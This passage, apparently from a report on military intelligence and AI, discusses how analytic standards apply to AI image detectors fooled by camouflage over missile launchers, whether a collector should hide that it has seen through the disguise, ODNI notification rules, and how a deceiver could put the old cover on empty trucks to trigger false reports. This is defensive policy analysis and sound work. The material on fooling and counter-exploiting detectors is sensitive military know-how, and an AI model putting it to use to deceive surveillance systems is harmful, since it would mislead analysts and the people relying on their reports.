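Separate rules govern finished reports. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, including "possible denial and deception", and to weigh other explanations. It doesn't mention AI. Read strictly, it would require an analyst who reports that no launchers were seen to say that a detector had set aside nearly all the pictures, and whether anyone had checked them. ODNI last revised the standards in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. The Belfer Center at Harvard University (2024) called for an update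 to clarify who owns the analysis.

### Concealing the discovery

A collector who has seen through a disguise may not want the deceiver to know. If the deceiver keeps using the same cover, the cover marks every launcher beneath it. The deceiver may take the collector's inaction as proof that the cover works and spend money putting it on more vehicles.

To preserve the advantage, the collector can't act on everything it learns. In the Second World War, Allied commanders learned the routes of enemy supply convoys from decrypted messages. They sent reconnaissance aircraft over the convoys before attacking, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them. A collector could likewise fly a drone over a disguised launcher before striking it.

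If a collector keeps its discovery secret and only a small team uses the corrected detector, the rest of the organization and its allies keep getting reports from the fooled one. Wider warnings protect more people but make the secret more likely to leak. ODNI's directive favors warning. It requires agencies to notify the intelligence community's chief AI officer, as soon as practicable, of unexpected changes in their AI that could seriously harm another agency's work. That officer can share the notice with other agencies.

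The deceiver may also work out what has happened and put the old cover on empty trucks. Software trained to treat the cover as a sign of a launcher would then report launchers that don't exist. The collector can guard against this by regularly checking a few covered vehicles with a different sensor.
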